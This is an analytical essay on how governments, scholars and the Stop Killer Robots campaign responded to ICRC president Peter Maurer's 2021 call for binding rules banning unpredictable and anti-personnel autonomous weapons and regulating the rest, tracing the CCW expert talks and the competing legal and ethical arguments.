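# How states, campaigners and critics responded to Peter Maurer's position on autonomous weapons

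## What Maurer and the ICRC proposed in May 2021

Autonomous weapons select and strike targets without further human intervention once a person has activated them. On 12 May 2021 Peter Maurer, then president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), asked governments to adopt new, binding international law on these weapons. He made the request at an online briefing, in a speech titled *We must decide what role we want human beings to play*, and the ICRC published a written position and a background paper the same day. The ICRC wanted states to ban autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects people cannot predict, and to limit the rest. Campaigners welcomed the proposals, but governments disagreed about them.

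### The ICRC and the law of war

The ICRC is a neutral humanitarian organisation founded in 1863 and based in Geneva. It is an association under Swiss law but has a status equivalent to that of an international organisation. States adopted the first Geneva Convention in 1864 on its initiative. The Geneva Conventions of 1949, which bind every state, give the ICRC its present mandate to help the victims of war and promote the laws that protect them. The ICRC's *Our mandate and mission* calls the organisation the guardian of international humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, and says that it has long pressed governments to adapt that law to new weapons.

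The ICRC cannot make law itself, but Frank Sauer, a researcher at the University of the Federal Armed Forces in Munich, said in Defense One's *Red Cross Calls for More Limits on Autonomous Weapons* (2021) that its stance had greatly affected the earlier bans on blinding lasers and anti-personnel mines. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, expected many states to "take their cues from the ICRC" on autonomous weapons too. Scharre's forecast, like Sauer's comment, was an early reaction to Maurer's speech.

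The argument relies mainly on three duties in IHL. Distinction requires the parties to a conflict to tell civilians from combatants, and civilian objects from military ones, and to attack only combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Precautions require attackers to do everything feasible to verify the target, limit harm to civilians, and call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful. The law also protects anyone who is *hors de combat* (out of the fight), such as a soldier who is surrendering or badly wounded. All of these duties fall on human beings. A weapon cannot be held accountable for a breach, so a person has to judge the attack before it happens.

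### The treaty, the expert group and the consensus rule

Maurer hoped that states would act on the proposals in several forums and named one of them, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). According to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), the treaty's purpose is to ban or restrict weapons that cause unnecessary suffering to combatants or strike civilians indiscriminately. The convention contains only general provisions. The bans and restrictions are in five protocols, which cover weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, and any member may propose another. Supporters of a new treaty prefer the 1995 blinding-laser protocol as a precedent because states agreed to it before anyone had used the weapon. Members hold a Review Conference every five years, and the sixth was due in December 2021, seven months after the speech.

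CCW members have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014, and since 2017 mainly in a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which is open to every member state despite its name. The group was split from the start over whether existing law is clear enough or these weapons need new rules, as Bruun recounts in *Intergovernmental efforts to address the challenges posed by autonomous weapon systems*, written for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI).

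The GGE works by consensus. The law and policy site Just Security explains that every state has to accept any language that goes into the group's final report, and ICT4Peace's *Geneva Talks on Autonomous Weapons* notes that "any one state can block progress". Le Poidevin (2026) reported for Reuters that the talks now involve 128 states. A majority in favour of a treaty, however large, cannot produce one inside the CCW, so the ICRC's proposals had to win over even the states least inclined to accept them.

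### What counts as an autonomous weapon

Maurer defined an autonomous weapon as one that selects its targets and uses force against them "without human intervention", relying on sensors and a generalised "target profile". The profile describes the kind of thing the user wants to hit by features a sensor can measure. For a type of military vehicle, it might combine shape, heat or radar signature, speed and direction. Once a person activates the weapon, it fires when its sensors detect something that matches the profile. So the user does not choose the specific target, and may not know exactly when or where the weapon will strike.

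Navies already rely on weapons of this kind. Defense One gives the example of the Phalanx system, which detects missiles coming at a ship and fires on them. The crew know what sort of object will trigger it, and at sea there is seldom anything similar nearby. Maurer asked the audience to imagine the same mechanism in a place full of civilians. In his scenario, a weapon's profile for troop transports also fits similarly shaped civilian buses, so it starts striking every bus over a wide area, and the user cannot turn it off.

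In its background paper, the ICRC (2021) treated a weapon as autonomous if no person chooses the specific target. This excludes an armed drone whose operator picks each target by remote control, but arguably includes a landmine, as a crude case, because the definition doesn't require artificial intelligence. Some remote-controlled "sentry guns" at borders and military bases come close to meeting the definition. They already pick out human targets on their own, but to the ICRC's knowledge a person still had to authorise each use of force, and removing that step would take a software upgrade or just a change of doctrine.

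The ICRC deliberately defined autonomous weapons broadly. Its *Views of the International Committee of the Red Cross* (2016) explained that a definition wide enough to cover weapons already in service lets states ask what makes some of them acceptable. But under such a definition, a ban on all autonomous weapons would include ship defences, which helps to explain why the ICRC proposed something more selective.

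### The three recommendations

The ICRC asked states to adopt legally binding rules with this content:

1. A ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons, meaning systems whose design or manner of use leaves them with effects that "cannot be sufficiently understood, predicted and explained".
2. A ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons, meaning systems "designed or used to apply force against persons".
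3. Regulation of all other autonomous weapons, through a combination of four kinds of limit:
   - limits on the types of target, such as allowing only objects that are "military objectives by nature";
   - limits on how long the weapon operates, over how large an area and at what scale;
   - limits on the situations of use, such as allowing it only where there are no civilians or civilian objects;
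   - requirements for human–machine interaction, so that people can supervise the weapon effectively and can intervene and deactivate it in time.

Rules like these, which prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate all others, are known as a two-tier approach. The ICRC itself used the words "such as" in the first and third limits, and in 2021 it was offering those restrictions as examples of what states might agree to.

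### Which reasons are legal and which are ethical

Maurer said new rules should clarify how existing law constrains autonomous weapons and should also add to that law, partly to address ethical concerns. The recommendations rely on these two purposes to very different degrees.

The ban on unpredictable weapons would mostly clarify existing law. Customary IHL, which binds states whether or not they have signed a particular treaty, already forbids weapons that are indiscriminate by nature, meaning those that nobody can direct at a specific military objective or whose effects nobody can limit as the law requires. The ICRC reasoned that people who cannot reasonably anticipate what will trigger an autonomous weapon cannot direct it or limit its effects in this way. They also cannot explain afterwards why it struck a particular person, which investigators would need to know to hold anyone accountable.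 The ICRC worried most about machine learning, where software derives its own rules from data and even engineers struggle to explain how it reaches a result. Some of these systems may keep changing their targeting parameters in use, after their legal review has ended.

The weak point is the word "sufficiently", because the ICRC named no threshold at which a weapon becomes too unpredictable. It accepted that every autonomous weapon is unpredictable to a degree, since the user never knows the exact target, time and place of an attack. Scharre told Defense One that if the recommendations gained ground, the debate would turn to what makes a weapon "unpredictable".

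The ICRC based its proposed ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons mainly on ethics. It argued that weapons and software, however sophisticated, lack the moral agency and responsibility that people have. If no one deliberates over a killing, no one has made a morally responsible decision or recognised the dignity of the person killed. An automatic process also removes the possibility that a soldier who may lawfully shoot will decide not to. The background paper's term for the result is "death by algorithm".

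The legal argument for this ban is about risk. A sensor profile would have to separate lawful human targets from protected ones, and the difference often lies in intent and context. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025), a later and fuller treatment, gives examples. A civilian who steals weapons from a military base to sell them keeps their protection from attack, but one who steals them to help the enemy loses it for as long as they take part in the fighting. Some states read a white flag as surrender and others as a wish to talk. A soldier laying down a rifle may look to a sensor much like one about to raise it. A person's status can also change within seconds, long after the commander activated the weapon. Because of such difficulties, the ICRC concluded in 2021 that it was "difficult to envisage realistic combat situations" in which using autonomous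 weapons against people would not carry a significant risk of violations. This falls short of saying that existing law already bans every such weapon, so the case for the ban also depends on the ethical argument. In support of the ban, the ICRC also cited the treaty ban on anti-personnel landmines as a precedent and said that, apart from landmines, it knew of no anti-personnel autonomous weapons in use.

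The ethical argument also applies to some weapons outside the ban it supports, though. Maurer named tanks among the objects that autonomous weapons might still attack, and a strike on a crewed tank kills people whom no one individually chose. The ICRC observed that people who agree that an algorithm should not decide who dies do not always make clear whether this rules out all autonomous weapons, those that endanger people, or only those that target people directly. It chose the last and narrowest option for its ban because it thought the concern was "most acute" there. That limit is reasonable, but it does not follow from the principle alone.

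The four limits on the remaining weapons come chiefly from IHL. The user makes the legal judgement at launch, but the facts may change before the strike. The first limit removes much of this danger by restricting targets to objects that are military by nature, such as military radars and warships, which will still be military objectives an hour later. A civilian car is a lawful target only while the enemy is using it for military action, and an identical car nearby may be carrying a family. The second limit restricts the duration, area and number of strikes, which leaves less opportunity for unexpected changes. The third confines use to places without civilians, such as the high seas away from shipping lanes or a fenced military compound, so that any unexpected changes do less harm. The fourth requires human supervision, which gives the user a chance to stop an attack that has gone wrong,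 as the duty of precautions requires. The limits also rest partly on ethics, since a weapon that targets only objects can still kill bystanders.

The ICRC said armed forces were mostly keeping to limits like these already, and it wanted to make that practice law before it weakened. It saw pressure against such limits because autonomous weapons react faster than human operators, keep working when an enemy jams communications, and allow large swarms with few personnel. Supporters add that they could be more precise than other weapons, or better than humans at obeying IHL. The ICRC replied to the second claim that the proper comparison is between people using weapons whose targets they choose and people using weapons whose targets they do not, rather than between humans and machines. That is fair, since a person launches the weapon in both cases. But the ICRC also asserted that autonomous weapons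 make every difficulty of complying with IHL worse and reduce precision. It argued this from how the weapons work, without offering data. One would have to test whether it holds for a particular weapon in a particular setting.

### What was new, and what stayed open

The ICRC had come to this position slowly. Its *Autonomous weapon systems* (2015), a statement to a CCW meeting that April, told governments that the ICRC was "not at this time calling for a ban, nor a moratorium". It asked them to work out what makes human control of a weapon meaningful, and closed by asking whether a machine could ever acceptably make life-and-death decisions on the battlefield. A year later the ICRC favoured limits based on human control, but did not specify that they should be set by treaty. In March 2019 it was still asking whether the world needed new "policies, standards or rules".

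The ICRC said it had urged "internationally agreed limits" since 2015 while leaving their legal form open. Its earlier papers already contained much of the third recommendation, including limits on targets, area and duration, and requirements for supervision. In May 2021 it added that the limits should be binding law and singled out two classes of weapon for prohibition. *ICRC calls for new legal rules on autonomous weapons*, by the British campaign group Article 36, described both the call for law and the structure of the rules as significant.

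Maurer said it was up to states to decide whether to adopt new rules and what those rules should contain, and he invited comments to refine the ICRC's recommendations. He also welcomed other work alongside a treaty, such as a political declaration, common policy standards or guidance on good practice. The background paper added national moratoria and technical standards for testing. In the ICRC's view, these could complement binding rules. A government that wanted only a declaration could also quote this part of Maurer's statement, but it would have to leave out the recommendation for binding rules that came before it.

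Maurer left office in September 2022, after ten years. The ICRC's *Mirjana Spoljaric Egger assumes the presidency* records that Spoljaric, a Swiss diplomat and former UN official, succeeded him on 1 October. She kept his position on autonomous weapons. In April 2023 she told a conference in Luxembourg that the organisation wanted "clear and binding" international constraints, and both bans reappear in the ICRC's 2025 position paper and its 2026 edition. If anything, the wording has become stricter. In 2021 the ICRC gave limiting targets to military objectives by nature as an example of a possible restriction. By 2025 it wanted states to allow no other targets, and it had added a demand that any weapon its user cannot supervise and switch off must be able to destroy or neutralise itself.

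## How governments answered in the 2021 Geneva talks

The first expert reactions were hopeful. Frank Sauer told Defense One that Maurer's announcement was "potentially game-changing" and would set the course for later negotiations. Paul Scharre called the position nuanced because it drew on the views of both campaigners, some of whom wanted a total ban, and the US government, which wanted compliance with the existing laws of war. Over the rest of 2021, support grew in Geneva for binding rules and for a two-tier approach. But several military powers still opposed a treaty, and the CCW's consensus rule allowed them to block negotiations.

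### What the states wanted

The GGE met on 3–13 August, 24 September–1 October and 2–8 December, according to UNODA. Its mandate was about to expire, so it had to agree on recommendations before the Sixth Review Conference opened on 13 December. Halfway through the August session, the group's chair, Belgian ambassador Marc Pecsteen de Buytswerve, circulated a paper of possible recommendations, and states spent the rest of the year arguing over versions of it.

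The largest camp wanted binding law. Costa Rica, Panama, Peru, the Philippines, Sierra Leone and Uruguay formed a group of six in 2021. By December, Argentina, Ecuador, El Salvador, Guatemala, Kazakhstan, Nigeria and Palestine had joined, making it the Group of 13. Human Rights Watch (2021) recorded in a briefing paper that the group, when it had ten members, proposed a new CCW protocol containing both of the ICRC's bans and a ban on "fully autonomous" weapons. Brazil, Chile and Mexico, which usually spoke together, wanted to prohibit weapons that lacked human control or were too complex for a person to understand. Austria argued that only clear, binding rules would end the legal uncertainty. Between the first two sessions, it also hosted a virtual conference on human control, which Acheson and Pytlak (2021) described in *Austria's conference on autonomous weapons offers bold support for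 a ban*.

Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty, found that most states that gave a view in September wanted new law. It counted at least 20 individual states, plus the Non-Aligned Movement, a large bloc of mainly developing countries. China's position is unclear. Bruun lists it among the states that had recommended a binding instrument, while Human Rights Watch found that it took no clear position on whether existing law was adequate.

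France and Germany wanted a political agreement, possibly as early as December. They proposed rejecting "fully" autonomous weapons and accepting duties, though not legally binding ones, to keep control over "partially" autonomous weapons. They did not support a ban on targeting people. Pecsteen's paper adopted their distinction and described the unacceptable weapons as "systems designed to operate outside any framework of human command and control".

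Richard Moyes of the campaign group Article 36 thought this definition covered almost nothing. In *CCW Group of Governmental Experts August 2021 meeting analysis*, Moyes (2021) pointed out that a commander who activates a weapon has arguably already brought it within a framework of command. The ban would then apply only to weapons that operate before anyone deliberately uses them, and no army has a reason to build those. It would also permit a weapon whose user orders the launch with no idea what the weapon will do. Moyes proposed asking instead whether the user can understand how the weapon works, rely on it to work that way, and limit where and for how long it operates enough to predict its effects. This is close to what the ICRC meant by predictability. Moyes was arguing for a treaty, but delegations also doubted that states could regulate weapons by their level of autonomy. By the end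 of the year, most delegations preferred to regulate how armed forces use them.

The United States opposed a treaty and promoted a non-binding code of conduct. Russia held that existing IHL was sufficient and opposed any new norms, though it would accept a manual or a compendium of existing rules. Portugal had suggested such a compendium without ruling out a treaty, and several opponents of a treaty took up the idea. Austria replied that academics and civil society had already done this work, and the Philippines called the compendium a "distraction".

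These opponents were divided. *Disrupting denialism* (Acheson, 2021), a campaigner's report on the August session, describes France losing patience with Russia, which called for more information but opposed new mechanisms that could have supplied it. Participants in that session also disagreed over a paragraph on algorithmic bias, the risk that software trained on skewed data will misjudge some groups of people more often than others. Argentina, Austria, Brazil, the ICRC and others supported the paragraph. India, Russia and the United States opposed it, while France, Japan, the United Kingdom and several others wanted more study and softer wording.

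### The split over the ICRC's own limits

States that agreed something had to change still disagreed about the ICRC's proposals on targets. Argentina, Palestine and the Philippines backed limiting autonomous weapons to attacking objects that are military by nature, which would rule out targeting people. France, the Netherlands and Switzerland doubted that this was legally feasible, according to Bruun, and the GGE reached no consensus.

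Their doubt has a legal basis. IHL permits attacks on enemy combatants and on civilian objects that the enemy is using for military action, so a text that only restates IHL cannot limit autonomous weapons to targets such as warships and radars. States could agree to a stricter rule in a treaty, as they did for anti-personnel mines. But because existing law does not require the restriction, the ICRC would have to persuade them with its arguments about ethics and risk.

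### The December meetings

For the last session, Pecsteen proposed a political declaration on what the GGE had achieved and a new mandate to work towards an "instrument". India, Turkey and the United States found the draft declaration too far-reaching. Austria, Brazil, Chile, Ireland and Mexico objected to the alternative, a declaration that merely repeated the 11 guiding principles the GGE had adopted in 2019. The United States worried that the word "instrument" implied a treaty. Russia rejected the whole plan and wanted to renew the 2019 mandate unchanged.

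The GGE agreed on only a few paragraphs, one of which recorded that it had considered various proposals without reaching consensus. Most of the substance went into the chair's summary, which carries less weight than agreed text.

Maurer then appealed directly to the Review Conference in a recorded address, *Autonomous weapon systems raise ethical concerns for society* (Maurer, 2021). He repeated the May recommendations and asked for "a decision to start negotiations". The conference instead adopted a compromise, instructing the GGE to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures". It gave the group ten days of meetings in 2022, although most delegations had wanted 15 or 20. Sixteen states, including Austria, Brazil, Germany, the Netherlands and Switzerland, said in a joint protest that states should use a veto "responsibly and seldom".

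Accounts differ on who was to blame. Bruun reports that many delegations saw Russia as a significant obstacle in the GGE, while The Japan Times reported that Japan, the United States and other countries had blocked progress towards binding measures. These accounts can both be right, because Russia resisted nearly every substantive recommendation, whereas the United States was willing to agree on non-binding ones. If Russia had given way, the conference might have produced a stronger declaration, but probably not the treaty negotiations that Maurer had asked for.

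### The argument that existing law is enough

The United States made the fullest case for relying on existing law in a 2024 submission to the UN Secretary-General. It started from a premise the ICRC accepts, that IHL binds people and not machines. It argued that nobody therefore has to show that a weapon can weigh civilian harm against military advantage, because the commander does the weighing and the weapon is a tool for carrying out the decision. It also argued that no rule of IHL forbids a tool that selects and engages targets. Armed forces, it said, have used such tools for decades without legal controversy, including the Aegis and Patriot air-defence systems and missiles that lock on to a target after launch. In the 2021 talks, France, Japan and Russia likewise maintained that IHL does not explicitly require human involvement.

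The submission also distinguishes human judgement from human control. An operator who reflexively presses a button to approve every strike a machine recommends has control of the weapon but exercises hardly any judgement. Taking control away from people can also serve their intentions better. For example, a US Air Force system takes over an aircraft that is about to fly into the ground and returns control to the pilot once the danger has passed. For this reason US policy avoids the term "meaningful human control" and requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which vary with the weapon and the situation.

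The last part of the case is humanitarian. Software that combines data from several sensors may identify targets more accurately. A weapon may hit a chosen point on a target from a chosen angle, and commanders with better information can wait longer before they fire. If autonomous weapons reduce civilian deaths, a ban would leave armies with "dumb" weapons that kill more civilians. On this view, IHL even encourages the use of autonomous weapons wherever they are the less dangerous choice.

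In 2023 the United States submitted draft articles to the GGE with Australia, Canada, Japan, Poland, South Korea and the United Kingdom. The articles would rule out weapons designed to target civilians, weapons whose attacks would invariably cause excessive civilian harm, and weapons whose attacks would not be the responsibility of the people using them. Combatants using any other autonomous weapon would have to exercise good faith and due diligence when relying on its autonomous functions. Whether that reliance was lawful could depend on the weapon's expected performance, the alternatives and the urgency of the situation. This is a two-tier approach, but both tiers spell out what the sponsors think IHL already requires.

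The State Department told Breaking Defense in March 2023 that it would not be responsible to start negotiating a treaty while states still disagreed about which weapons they meant and what the problem was. It wanted states to clarify existing law first, and argued that supporters of a treaty would need this work anyway. The 2024 submission also put clarifying the law first, and left open whether this would reveal any gaps.

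Human Rights Watch argues that the same disagreement is instead a reason to negotiate a treaty. If governments cannot agree on what the law requires of these weapons, some will use weapons that others consider illegal, and a treaty would settle the matter. It points out that states also disagreed about whether existing law allowed blinding lasers, and banned them in 1995 partly to make the law clear. This argument is a good answer to the claim that existing law is enough, but a weaker answer to the State Department's worry that negotiations would fail, since opening talks does not by itself persuade opponents.

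The long record of uncontroversial use is also weaker evidence than it looks, because it shows only that these weapons cause little trouble when used within certain limits. The ICRC points out that armed forces have mostly kept to limits like the ones it wants to make compulsory. It contrasts these weapons with mines, which armies used far more freely and with such bad results that states adopted special treaties to control them.

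The US submission lists possible benefits for precision but gives no figures comparing autonomous weapons with others. Many of these benefits do not depend on autonomy as the ICRC defines it. Better sensors, more exact aiming and a clearer picture of where civilians are would also help an operator who chooses each target, and Maurer said in May that the recommendations left such uses of technology open. The US argument is much stronger where a person is too slow, as in stopping an incoming missile, but the ICRC's proposals would permit that use.

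### Scholars against the ban on targeting people

Some legal scholars went further than the governments. Brian Cox, a former US Army legal adviser who taught at Cornell Law School, was the first to reply to Maurer at length. *In Backing Future Autonomous Weapons Ban, the ICRC Appears Intent on Repeating Past Mistakes* (Cox, 2021) traced the dispute to two ideas of what the law of war is for. If its purpose is to limit the effects of war, a ban on targeting people seems reasonable. If it starts from military necessity, which justifies any lawful measure needed to defeat the enemy quickly, an army can reasonably want more lethal weapons that keep its own soldiers further from danger. Cox thought neither view inherently wrong, but expected states to negotiate from military necessity because they are the ones that fight.

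Cox also accused the ICRC of preparing to go around the CCW, as it had over landmines and cluster munitions. That does not fit what Maurer did in 2021, when he presented the proposals to CCW members and then asked their Review Conference to act on them. The landmine and cluster munitions treaties had 164 and 110 members that year, and Cox considered them failures because they had not outlawed the weapons for states that hadn't joined. Human Rights Watch answers this kind of argument by saying that treaties can also influence states outside them. By its account, the United States, which never joined the cluster munitions treaty, had carried out only one strike with the weapons since other states adopted it. This is weak evidence, since one country's restraint may have had other causes.

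In *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, Kevin Jon Heller (2023), a professor of international law at the University of Copenhagen, attacked the usual legal argument for the ban, that a machine cannot tell who is a lawful target because it cannot read intentions. Heller answered that the law relies mostly on outward signs. A soldier in uniform is a lawful target whatever he is thinking, and a camera and software can recognise a uniform. Surrender also has to be expressed. Heller cites the ICRC's own commentary on the Geneva Conventions' First Additional Protocol, which describes soldiers laying down their arms and raising their hands, or waving a white flag. A machine could learn to recognise these acts, and because it has no instinct for self-preservation, it could wait longer than a frightened soldier before firing. Heller concedes that civilians who join the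 fighting are a harder case, in which intent sometimes matters.

Human Rights Watch counters that fighters often wear no uniform and deliberately blend in with civilians, and that a uniformed soldier may be wounded or trying to surrender. Judging such cases can require understanding tone of voice or local customs. Heller is more convincing on formal surrender, but the wounded are a real difficulty for his view. A soldier who is unconscious or badly hurt may give no signal, and Maurer had asked in May how an autonomous weapon would spare such people with nobody there to recognise their condition. Heller's evidence on recognition is also weak. He cites a commercial system that sorted photographs of consumer goods with about 95 percent accuracy, which is little evidence of how well a weapon would recognise people in smoke and mud, some of whom are trying to deceive its sensor. The ICRC (2026)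 maintains its view in a working paper for the GGE and adds that these weapons might violate the ban on giving "no quarter", which means fighting so as to leave no survivors.

In *Beyond the Ban*, Trabucco and Heller respond directly to the ICRC's 2021 paper, which they read as assuming that autonomous weapons will never be able to comply with IHL and that human soldiers reliably do. They dispute the second assumption with evidence from the 1991 Gulf War, in which friendly fire accounted for 24 percent of American casualties and destroyed 27 of the 35 US armoured vehicles lost. Noise, heat, lack of sleep and fear make soldiers worse at identifying targets, and gunners tend to see the enemy when they expect to. They call for research that compares humans and machines task by task, and do not claim to have shown that machines would do better.

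They overstate the ICRC's first assumption, since the ICRC wrote only of a significant risk of violations. The ICRC also rejects the comparison between soldiers and machines, but the comparison matters to its legal argument. If tests showed that a weapon identified lawful human targets more reliably than soldiers who choose their own targets, it would be hard to maintain that such weapons increase the risk of violations.

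Such a result would not refute the ethical argument, because no experiment can resolve the disagreement over it. Trabucco and Heller think that banning a weapon that obeys the law better than soldiers do would mean preferring more deaths to fewer merely because humans do the killing. Human Rights Watch, drawing on the scholar Peter Asaro, holds that human dignity depends on who decides to kill and how, as well as on the outcome.

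### What each position would do about the buses

In Maurer's example, a weapon mistakes civilian buses for troop transports and its user cannot stop it. The governments' positions lead to different results in this case. The table applies the ICRC's suggested limits as if states had adopted them, and takes the United States' position from the 2023 draft articles.

| Position | What it would forbid | When the rule takes effect |
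|---|---|---|
| ICRC | The weapon itself, if users cannot adequately foresee what will trigger it. Otherwise, using it near civilians or without a way to switch it off | From the design stage, and again before launch |
| Group of 13 | Any weapon without sufficient predictability, reliability or oversight | From the design stage |
| France and Germany | Probably nothing under their ban, because a commander launched the weapon. Non-binding duties of control would apply | During development and use |
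| United States | Launching the weapon without due diligence or feasible precautions | At planning and launch, given what the user knew |
| Russia | Whatever IHL already forbids, such as an indiscriminate attack | At each attack |

The ICRC's limit on types of target would not protect buses that a weapon mistakes for troop transports, because troop transports are military by nature and therefore permitted targets. The protection comes from the ICRC's other limits, on the area of use, the presence of civilians and human supervision.

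How much these differences matter depends on what the commander knows. Suppose tests have shown that the weapon confuses buses with transports, and the commander launches it anyway over a town with a bus service. That would breach existing IHL, so every government in the table would have to call it illegal. Now suppose the tests were careful but did not include the local model of bus. Under the US approach, the commander may have relied on the weapon in good faith and with due diligence. The strikes would then be what Pentagon policy calls "unintended engagements". Developers must work to prevent these, but the commander may not be guilty of anything. Under the ICRC's limits, the launch would be illegal whatever the tests showed, because there were civilians in the area and no one could switch the weapon off.

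So the ICRC's rules would add the most protection against honest mistakes. They would also put an army at a disadvantage by keeping it from using the weapon in that town when it would have hit only troop transports. Trabucco and Heller could object that soldiers make the same mistake, and they discuss a similar case in which tired or overloaded troops take a civilian truck for a military one. But a crew that has destroyed one bus may see what it has done and stop firing, whereas the weapon in Maurer's example will strike every other bus that fits the profile. Even if the weapon misidentified fewer vehicles on average than soldiers do, it could kill far more people in a single attack.

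## How the Stop Killer Robots campaign related to the ICRC's proposals

Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations, had campaigned for a treaty on autonomous weapons for eight years before Maurer's speech. It welcomed the ICRC's proposals, which by then closely matched its own. The campaign and the ICRC still differed on how to regulate the weapons they would permit, and on how long to keep working through the CCW.

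### From a ban to a two-tier treaty

Seven organisations agreed in New York in 2012 to form the campaign and launched it in London in 2013, according to Stop Killer Robots' *The story so far*. They wanted a pre-emptive ban on developing, producing or using "fully autonomous weapons". Human Rights Watch co-founded the campaign, and Richard Moyes of Article 36 has written on its behalf, so both groups judged the ICRC's proposals as campaign insiders. By June 2021 the campaign had 180 members in 67 countries.

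The ICRC invited campaigners to its first expert meeting on autonomous weapons in March 2014, but at first it did not join calls for a ban, a point it stressed in *Autonomous weapons* (2014).

The campaign revised its demand in November 2019 with *Key Elements of a Treaty on Fully Autonomous Weapons*, written by Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School. The proposed treaty would apply to every weapon whose sensors, rather than a person, determine what it attacks. States would accept a general duty to keep meaningful human control over the use of force. They would ban weapons that make such control impossible and accept rules, called "positive obligations", on how to keep control of the rest.

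Docherty chose the wide scope so that the treaty would cover every dangerous technology. But it also covered weapons that few people wanted to ban, so the treaty needed a second set of rules. In answers to common questions about the proposal, Docherty (2020) said the treaty would probably not restrict missile defences such as Phalanx or Israel's Iron Dome, because they attack munitions rather than people, work within tight limits and let a human override them.

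The campaign's support for a ban on targeting people became firmer in stages. In November 2019 it wrote only that a treaty "could" include one. Docherty listed the ban among the prohibitions three months later, and in June 2021 the campaign told CCW members that it was necessary. The campaign's slogan changed more slowly. In a statement for the campaign in November 2019, Human Rights Watch (2019) still asked for a treaty "to ban fully autonomous weapons". Stop Killer Robots (2025) later told a UN meeting that it had "consistently" sought a treaty ensuring human control since 2013. It had consistently sought a treaty, but this account obscured the change in what it wanted the treaty to contain.

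The campaign had therefore adopted a two-tier approach 18 months before Maurer proposed one. Ideas had also passed between the campaign and the ICRC. The 2019 paper took its definitions of predictability and reliability from an ICRC statement. To illustrate ethical concerns that others had raised, the ICRC's 2021 background paper cited Human Rights Watch's 2012 report on killer robots and an Article 36 note on targeting people.

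### The first responses

Human Rights Watch's *International Committee of the Red Cross Backs Killer Robot Ban* appeared the day after the speech and reported that the ICRC wanted governments to ban "fully autonomous weapons". The ICRC's recommendations do not use that phrase. The ICRC proposed banning two classes of autonomous weapon and only restricting the rest. The article mentions new rules to "prohibit and regulate" autonomous weapons but does not say what the ICRC would regulate.

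The headline is accurate only if "killer robots" means weapons without meaningful human control, as it did in the campaign's 2019 paper. By November 2021 the campaign was using the term for autonomous weapons in general, in the guide for policy makers *Stopping Killer Robots*, and by that definition the headline is wrong. The ICRC later wrote in *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) that the aim was "not to ban all autonomous weapons".

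Human Rights Watch thought the announcement might be a turning point, because states had not adopted an arms treaty in recent decades without the ICRC's support and participation. That is a reason to think the ICRC's support is necessary for a treaty, but not that it is sufficient.

Article 36 described the proposals more exactly and focused mainly on their structure. It saw an "emerging consensus" that the response should combine prohibitions with regulations, and found the same combination in the campaign's treaty elements and in an opinion from the French defence ministry's ethics committee. It wrote that states had talked past each other for years because they started from different definitions, and that a common structure would let them argue about specific rules. By August, Moyes thought this was already happening and was "forcing states to position themselves more distinctly" (*Drawing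 bold moral lines against autonomy in weapon systems*, 2021).

Moyes was right about the two-tier structure, but using it committed governments to very little. He acknowledged that some of the states using it wanted a treaty and others wanted only best practices. The draft articles that the United States and its allies submitted in 2023 also had two tiers, and both tiers restated what the sponsors considered existing law.

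Both groups also cited a UN report on fighting in Libya in 2020 as evidence that time was short. According to the report, drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems" had hunted down retreating forces. The ICRC had just said it knew of no anti-personnel autonomous weapons in use apart from landmines. The passage does not refute the ICRC's statement, since the word "or" leaves it unclear which weapons attacked people and whether they were operating autonomously.

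### Where the demands differed

| | ICRC in 2021 | Stop Killer Robots |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons that target people | Ban | Ban |
| Other weapons to ban | Those whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain | Those that people cannot use with meaningful human control |
| Remaining weapons | Limits on targets, duration, area, scale and situation, plus supervision and a way to deactivate | Duties to understand the weapon and its surroundings, and to limit its use enough to keep control |
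| General duty | None proposed | Meaningful human control over all use of force |
| Setting | Chiefly armed conflict | Armed conflict and policing |

The campaign and the ICRC propose nearly identical bans on autonomous weapons that target people, but the campaign gives an additional reason. It argues that sensors and software trained on biased data would do the most harm to communities that already face discrimination. It treats these weapons as an extreme case of "digital dehumanisation", its term for reducing people to data and then using the data in ways that harm them.

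The campaign and the ICRC differ more on the other ban, where the ICRC's test is almost entirely whether the weapon is predictable. The campaign treats predictability as one of several requirements that together make human control meaningful. Operators also need to understand the weapon and the place where they use it, and have time to deliberate. The weapon should allow them to intervene, and there should be limits on where and how long it operates. Merely switching it on does not count as meaningful control.

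A hypothetical seabed weapon fires torpedoes at one class of warship, which it recognises by engine noise. Trials have shown exactly what triggers it, and no other vessel in the area sounds similar. But once laid, it stays armed for years and nobody can switch it off. It might pass the ICRC's test, because its users understand what it will do, but it would fail the campaign's, because the 2021 guide would prohibit any weapon whose operating time people cannot limit. The ICRC would still object to the weapon under its third recommendation, which calls for limits on duration and a means of deactivation.

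It is harder to find a weapon that only the ICRC would ban, since the campaign would also ban weapons whose triggers people cannot predict or understand. The best example is a well-understood weapon that a commander sends into a crowded city without knowing what it will meet there. The ICRC's ban would apply because it covers weapons "designed or used" in an unpredictable way. The campaign's 2019 prohibitions would not apply, because they covered only weapons that are unacceptable by design, but the commander would still have broken the campaign's proposed general duty of control.

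The campaign's term "meaningful", like the ICRC's "sufficiently", does not specify a threshold, and critics call it too abstract for a treaty. Docherty answered that the law already uses standards of this kind, such as the "effective control" over subordinates that can make a commander criminally liable. She also preferred "control" to the American term "judgment", because judgement is only thought, whereas control includes the ability to make the machine act on it. The United States objects that an operator can have control while exercising little judgement. Both objections can be true, and the ICRC avoids choosing between the terms by asking for both control and judgement.

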